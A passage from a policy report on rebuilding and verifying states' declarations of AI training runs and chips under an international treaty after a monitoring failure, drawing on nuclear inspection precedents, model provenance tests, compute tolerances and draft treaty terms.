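A state would probably be more willing to let inspectors query a model than to hand over its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used only queries to test whether one model was derived from another, on more than 600 models. Between 90 and 95 percent of the derived models their test identified were correct matches, but it missed 10 to 20 percent of all derived models.

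| Test | Access to the model | Other material needed |
|---|---|---|
| Descent (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Weights of the possible relative |
| Descent (Nikolić and colleagues) | Queries | Queries to the possible relative and to unrelated models |
| Order of stages (*Fresh in memory*) | Internal values, so in practice the weights | Data from each stage |
| Order of data (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Queries | Training data in its original order |
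| Teacher (Rawat and colleagues) | Queries that return probabilities | An earlier version and text from possible teachers |
| Size (Denain) | Queries | Test scores and compute of comparable models |

Query access also lets a state connect inspectors to a different model from the one it declared. A cluster that both sides trust, which Shavit proposed for repeating parts of a training run, would help. The state could load the declared weights onto it, and inspectors could run both kinds of test without taking a copy away.

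### Deleted and undeclared models

Reprocessing leaves large volumes of waste, but a model can be deleted without leaving anything behind. Careless staff might forget a backup or leave recoverable fragments on a drive, but a determined owner can overwrite every copy or destroy the drives, and a destroyed drive does not show what it held. Power and network records might still show that a large computation took place.

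Investigators also cannot test a model that nobody has shown them. If a state trained a model in secret and never used it to make a declared one, every declared model could still pass every test. The tests therefore cannot establish that a state has declared every model it trained.

Investigators can still benefit from checking the models they do have. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests verifying that every publicly available model corresponds to a reported training run. If they all do, a large unreported run is less likely. This inference is reasonable for companies, which usually train large models to sell access to them, but much less reasonable for a military programme that has no need to publish anything.

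The tests can also show that a model did not come from its declared run alone. Its ancestors matter even if they were neither secret nor prohibited. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage started Solar Open 2 with weights from Solar Open 1, including 5.69 billion shared parameters. Declaring only the later run's computing would understate the total used to produce Solar Open 2.

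### Two declared models with a common ancestor

Suppose one of the states in the forged-key case declares two models, A and B, with the same architecture. It says developers started training both on 1 March, from different random weights, and used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each. Investigators compare the weights and get a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the models are almost certainly related.

The test cannot show which model came first, but neither finished model existed on 1 March, so neither can have been the other's starting point. The developers might have used the same random starting weights for both by mistake, copied weights from one run to the other partway through, or started both from a public model. Investigators can compare A and B with public models, ask for the random starting weights and, if the early checkpoints survive, repeat the first steps of each run.

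If none of these explanations holds, both models must descend from a third model, C, which is missing from the declaration. The reasoning is the same as in North Korea, where plutonium and waste with different isotopes pointed to undeclared reprocessing. It works here only because the state declared two descendants of C, which could be matched to each other.

The data-order test would not have revealed C. If developers took C and trained it on the declared data in the declared order, the resulting model would pass.

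Suppose that A also scores 12 points above the trend for its declared compute. If the developers' methods were as efficient as those behind the trend, this score implies a total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, of which 2.7 × 10²⁶ went into C. If their methods were five times as efficient, the total falls to 6 × 10²⁵, leaving 3 × 10²⁵ for C. If they were 64 times as efficient, A's declared compute would be enough to explain its score. The descent test would still show that C existed, but A's score could not show how large C's training run was.

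The state's chips give an upper limit on the size of C's training run. If they could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 March beyond the work that investigators have verified, C's run could have been that large, or larger if the state had also rented chips. Investigators would then ask for C and its training records. If the state replied that it had deleted C, investigators could not confirm this and would have to assume that a copy might still exist.

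## Treaty terms for rebuilding AI declarations

Investigators who infer that a state trained an undeclared model will ask for the model and its records. Whether the state provides them depends largely on what it agreed to before the dispute. The four nuclear investigations are the best available guide to what such an agreement should contain.

### The four nuclear cases side by side

| | South Africa | North Korea | Libya | Iran |
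|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Wide access, with cover stories about weapons sites until 1993 | Access to declared sites, refusal at two suspected waste sites | Wide access after the 2003 disclosure, with some omissions | Monitoring cut in stages from 2021, most sites closed since June 2025 |
| Surviving records | Plant records from the mid-1970s, few weapons papers | Few operating records supplied | Few Libyan records | Camera recordings under seal in Iran, not reviewed |
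| Physical evidence | HEU, poorly measured tails, waste drums | Plutonium and waste samples | Yellowcake, centrifuge parts, uranium particles | Uranium measured until June 2025 |
| Outside information | Little, since suppliers stayed unnamed | American satellite photographs | Suppliers, middlemen, other governments | Satellite images |
| Duration | 2 years to the main finding, 19 to the broader conclusion | Open since 1992 | Nearly 5 years | Open since 2021 |
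| Outcome | "Reasonable to conclude" that the accounts were consistent | Non-compliance, amount of plutonium unknown | Statements "not inconsistent" with the findings | Diversion not ruled out |

South Africa and Libya disclosed the most, and only their investigations reached a conclusion. But both had already chosen to give up their weapons programmes, so their cases cannot show that a good procedure would have worked on a state that hadn't made that choice. A state that declares its training runs would normally keep its chips and models, so it would be more like Iran under the 2015 deal than like South Africa.

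The nuclear cases are better evidence of how investigations fail. When North Korea unloaded its reactor, inspectors could no longer tell where each fuel rod had been in the core, and this would have been true whatever the government's motives. This one example is enough to show that a treaty should protect such evidence.

### Fixing the period in doubt and freezing records

No state has tried to rebuild AI declarations after a failure. A procedure based on the nuclear record would begin by setting the period in doubt. In the forged-key case, the period could start with the software update 18 months ago, but it is safer to start with the last declaration that inspectors checked without relying on the chips' signatures. If they last counted the chips by hand two months before the update, the period starts with that count. It ends when inspectors have confirmed that the repair is on the chips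 and have counted them again, not when the manufacturer releases the repair. For simplicity, this section assumes that the period is exactly 18 months.

The next step, freezing all relevant records, has to happen within days because detailed chip readings may survive only that long. South African officials destroyed most of their weapons papers in a week. The freeze order should therefore take effect as soon as anyone reports the weakness to the inspectorate, and it should also bind cloud companies, utilities and chip suppliers. Inspectors can collect cryptographic commitments to the frozen files, without reading them, to guard against later changes.

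*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to answer it. Its dispute article does not require the state to preserve records in the meantime, so a gap in the records could arise.

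The draft does address the risk of new violations by requiring owners to switch off chips if inspectors can no longer verify how they are being used. In the forged-key case, this would prevent further hidden training while inspectors installed other monitors. But at the rental price of $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day.

### New declarations and honest corrections

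Each state would then submit a new declaration. A list of current models and chips would not be enough. In a United Nations study of weapons material, Podvig, Diakov and colleagues (2017), in *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks*, explain that inspectors can check a declared stock only if the state also declares how it arose:

current stock = total production − (material used in tests + waste + non-weapons uses)

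For AI, the corresponding account covers every chip-hour in the period, divided into training, experiments, serving customers and idle time. The declaration should also list every large model from the period, including deleted models and those used as starting points for others. Before revealing their declarations, the two states should exchange commitments that fix the contents, so that neither can adjust its account to fit what the other already knows.

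First declarations will contain mistakes. South Africa's declared HEU grew as workers measured old scrap, with no sign of bad faith. Podvig and colleagues expect states to correct their figures for old production sites as verification proceeds. A treaty could give states 90 days to make corrections without penalty. After that, a correction would still count in the state's favour if it came before inspectors asked about it. Libya supplied much of its missing history only after outsiders had revealed parts of it, so its corrections were weaker evidence of openness.

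This protection should cover the late declaration but not the activity being declared. A state that admits to a prohibited model would avoid a penalty for leaving it out of earlier declarations, but would still have to give it up. Some states might therefore prefer to stay silent. A lighter penalty for the original violation would reduce that temptation, but it would also make the violation less risky.

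### Which sites to examine first

Inspectors cannot examine every site at once, so they should rank the sites by how much computing each could have done. Suppose one of the states had 100,000 H100 chips throughout the 18 months, with 60,000 at one site, 15,000 at each of two others, and 1,000 at each of ten more. The three largest sites would have had 90 percent of the capacity.

Inspectors should use the ranking to set the order of inspection, not to exclude sites, because even one small site could have supplied nearly enough computing to train GPT-4. In South Africa, the discrepancy at the lower-priority enrichment plant was still unresolved when inspectors issued their main finding.

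Scher and colleagues consider a similar ranking for a first declaration of chips. States would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. They acknowledge that this schedule would give states more time to hide smaller clusters. In a re-baselining, inspectors could reduce this risk by freezing records at all sites on the first day and staggering only the visits.

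### Evidence that does not share the failed component

At each site, investigators should check the declaration against at least two kinds of evidence that do not depend on the failed component. Inspectors did something similar in Libya, where they compared equipment with suppliers' records, and in South Africa, where they compared the AEC's accounts with the arms manufacturer's.

In the forged-key case, this rule excludes the attestations, location reports that the chips signed, and any log whose dates come only from the chips. Utility bills and an independent network log would qualify as two kinds of evidence. Power readings and cooling readings would be a poor pair if the same operator kept both.

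Staff are another source. Baker and colleagues list the people who would probably know about secret training in a declared data centre: the engineers who worked on it, the officials who ordered it, the specialists who defeated the monitoring, and the people who managed the cluster. The list also includes engineers on permitted projects that the state altered to hide the secret one. They may be especially useful witnesses because they could describe the alteration without knowing its purpose.

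### A tolerance in FLOP

Investigators will never account for every chip-hour, so the treaty has to state how much unexplained computing is acceptable. One option is to set the limit as a share of each state's total. Podvig and colleagues mention that the United States, Russia and the IAEA once considered treating 1 percent of a country's stock as the significant quantity. This is a generous allowance for countries with large stocks. They put 1 percent of all the HEU each country has produced at 12 tonnes for Russia and 8 tonnes for the United States, enough for 400 to 600 weapons.

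A fixed amount is better for AI, because a percentage would give the largest allowance to the state with the most chips. If states must declare every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the tolerance should be no higher than that. Investigators should keep the account in chip-hours and convert only the unexplained remainder to FLOP, so that uncertainty about utilization affects the remainder and not the whole total. At the H100's 16-bit speed and 60 percent utilization, the top of the usual range, the calculation is:

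total chip-hours = 100,000 × 548 days × 24 ≈ 1,315 million

FLOP per chip-hour = 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.60 ≈ 2.14 × 10¹⁸

chip-hours within the tolerance = 10²⁵ ÷ (2.14 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 4.7 million

The investigators would have to account for all but about 0.36 percent of the chip-hours, whereas the American plutonium audit had a discrepancy of 2.1 percent. The AI target would be even harder to meet if the chips could have used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

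Rebuilding a declaration may still be possible because investigators need not learn exactly what the chips did. If reliable network records show that a group of chips exchanged too little data for a large training run during certain hours, investigators can exclude those hours even if the workload remains unknown. They must also check that declared jobs needed all the time the state assigns them. If a rerun suggests that a job should have taken 80 days instead of 100, the other 20 days count as unexplained.

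Suppose 35 million chip-hours remain unaccounted for after this work. They could have provided up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than seven times the tolerance. The investigators would not have found a violation, but they could not report that the declaration was complete.

### Wording the finding

The IAEA sorted Libya's statements into two grades, those it had confirmed and those it merely could not contradict. An AI treaty could keep both grades and add others for statements to which inspectors can assign neither.

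| Finding | Basis | Forged-key example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Two independent kinds of evidence support the statement | Reruns and power bills match the declared training runs |
| Not inconsistent | Nothing credible contradicts the statement, but investigators cannot confirm it | Staff say that a small site was closed for repairs, and its records are gone |
| Unresolved | Unexplained computing exceeds the tolerance | 35 million chip-hours remain |
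| Contradicted | Reliable evidence conflicts with the statement | Two declared models share an undeclared ancestor |
| Access refused | The state withholds something it agreed to provide | Inspectors cannot enter a listed data centre |

The last grade follows the North Korean precedent, where refusal of access was enough for a finding of non-compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could similarly define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

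Each finding should state the remaining uncertainty as a number, which the IAEA did not do for South Africa. For the forged-key case, the report would say that inspectors had confirmed the declared runs but could not exclude up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared training at known sites. It would report separately on the search for hidden data centres, for which a comparable upper limit may not be possible.

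Inspectors should not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Podvig and colleagues call this decision a political judgement that depends partly on trust between the states and on what they gain from the agreement.

### What states must agree before a failure

Much of the procedure is useless if the records no longer exist. Inspectors succeeded in South Africa partly because the country had kept its records well beyond the required five years. An AI agreement should require states to keep small records, such as job schedules, bills and commitments, for as long as the agreement lasts. For bulky records, a reasonable minimum is the working life of the chips plus the time an investigation might take.

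Storage is cheaper than its volume suggests. Baker and colleagues assume that a 2-terabyte drive costs $90 and compare the cost of storing data with the cost of processing it in a large model:

storage for one month ≈ $3.75 × 10⁻¹² per byte

processing ≈ $1.96 × 10⁻⁸ per byte

The storage adds about 0.02 percent to the cost of processing. Keeping the same data for 18 months would add about 0.34 percent. At the same price per drive, the drives for 10,000 copies of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model would cost about $365,000, less than 0.4 percent of a $100 million training run. Backups, servers and the extra data needed to resume training would multiply this figure, but a developer could still afford to keep many more checkpoints than it needs for its own work.

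Privacy is a stronger reason to delete records. Training data and customers' questions may include medical information or state secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some of this data for only a few days if inspectors find no discrepancies. That would suit routine checks but leave almost nothing to re-examine after an 18-month failure. Their other suggestions fit re-baselining better. A state could encrypt the data and keep it on its own territory, or inspectors could select a small random sample for long-term storage.

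The nuclear cases show the risks of leaving evidence with the inspected state, as in Iran, with an interested government, as in Libya's case, or in a single copy, as with the IAEA's notes on South Africa. Under an AI agreement, both states and a third party should therefore hold copies of the commitments. The third party could also hold encrypted copies of the most important records, with the decryption key split so that nobody could open them alone.

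The terms for access should be equally firm. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But an executive council, whose initial members are the United States and China, must first approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. For re-baselining, the treaty should grant automatic access to sites, including closed ones, once the inspectorate declares a period in doubt.

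Investigators will also need to find people who have changed jobs, so states should keep a list of who worked on each large run. The MIRI draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, but the researcher's own government may supervise the interview, which could discourage frank answers. The draft partly compensates by cancelling confidentiality contracts that would prevent disclosures and by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

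Inspectors should be able to check weights and code without taking them away. The draft lets them review training code and data at the site but forbids them to remove storage devices. A trusted cluster could provide the same protection for reruns, but the states would have to build it before the failure. Otherwise they would have to negotiate its design while each suspected the other of cheating.

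### Secrecy and cost

States may object that these terms would expose military or commercial work. The openness that would demonstrate compliance may also help a rival. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this a transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance* and consider it the central political difficulty for some agreements.

One reply is that states have accepted secrecy risks in arms control before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker argues that if engineers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing data, the remaining secrecy risks would be no worse than those states accepted in the nuclear case. Baker also roughly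 estimates that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less.

This argument is convincing for the locations of data centres but less so for rebuilding a declaration. Baker's study assumes that chips have built-in checks, which would let inspectors confirm compliance without seeing what the chips computed. A forged key disables those checks, and investigators then have to rely on schedules, traffic logs and interviews. These reveal more about a state's work, so the objection becomes stronger when investigators most need access. Baker also concedes that states currently give AI security a lower priority and may be willing to spend less on it.

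For military stocks, Podvig and colleagues describe "deferred verification". A state would declare the exact amount of material in a part of its nuclear complex closed to inspectors. It could remove material under supervision but not add any, and inspectors would check the declared amount once the closed part was empty. To conceal how much material is in each weapon, the state could include extra material in the total.

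The same arrangement could verify the number of chips in a military data centre, but not what they had computed, because a retired chip carries no reliable record of its past work. Inspectors would have to treat the site's whole capacity as unexplained. Over 18 months, 1,000 H100s closed to inspection could provide up to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the tolerance in the example. The treaty would have to cap the exemption at about 350 chips for the whole country, or the state would have to accept outside control, such as a verified limit on the network connections between the chips.

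Baker recommends starting with a limited system that states can later extend. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and inspectors visited research reactors long before they had access to every nuclear facility. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing verification hardware in data centres and building a data centre that all sides had checked. A treaty can require record-keeping before this hardware is in place, and a state that postponed keeping records would have less evidence to offer later.

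### Existing drafts and laws

To establish a baseline for chips, the MIRI draft would require each state to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, giving its location, the number and type of chips, and serial numbers where available. Each state would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would avoid the problem that Iran's discarded centrifuges created. Scher and colleagues suggest checking the first register against several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors.

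The draft has no equivalent baseline for models. States would have to report runs above 10²² FLOP before starting them, and could not carry out new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of a model from before the agreement could use at most 10²³ FLOP. But no article requires states to list their past training runs or existing models. Scher and colleagues reason that developers have already released the weights of many large models, so nobody could prevent people from using them. That is a good reason not to ban released models, but it does not apply to secret ones. Inspectors could not easily enforce the limit on further training for a model they did not know about.

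If a state discovers an unreported run above the limits, the draft also requires the state to report and stop it. This requirement could become a way for states to make honest corrections, but the draft promises no leniency to those that do.

The European Union's AI Act is the closest example in law, although it regulates companies rather than states. Developers that released general-purpose models in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with its rules for such models, which include requirements to document the computing used for training and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if some information about older training data is missing or disproportionately difficult to recover, the developer must disclose and justify the gap.

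This is a sensible way to treat old records, and a treaty could borrow it with one change. A company's justification can settle a regulatory question, but a rival state would have to consider that the explanation might be false. Under a treaty, a justified gap should therefore protect a state from a penalty for poor records without improving the finding, which would remain "not inconsistent", or "unresolved" if the gap exceeded the tolerance. The Act also excludes military systems and does not reach models kept entirely outside the European market, the ones a treaty partner would worry about most.

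As of late 2026, no known international agreement requires states to declare their AI chips or past training runs to one another. Where domestic laws such as the AI Act do not apply, developers still decide how long to keep the records needed for a first baseline.
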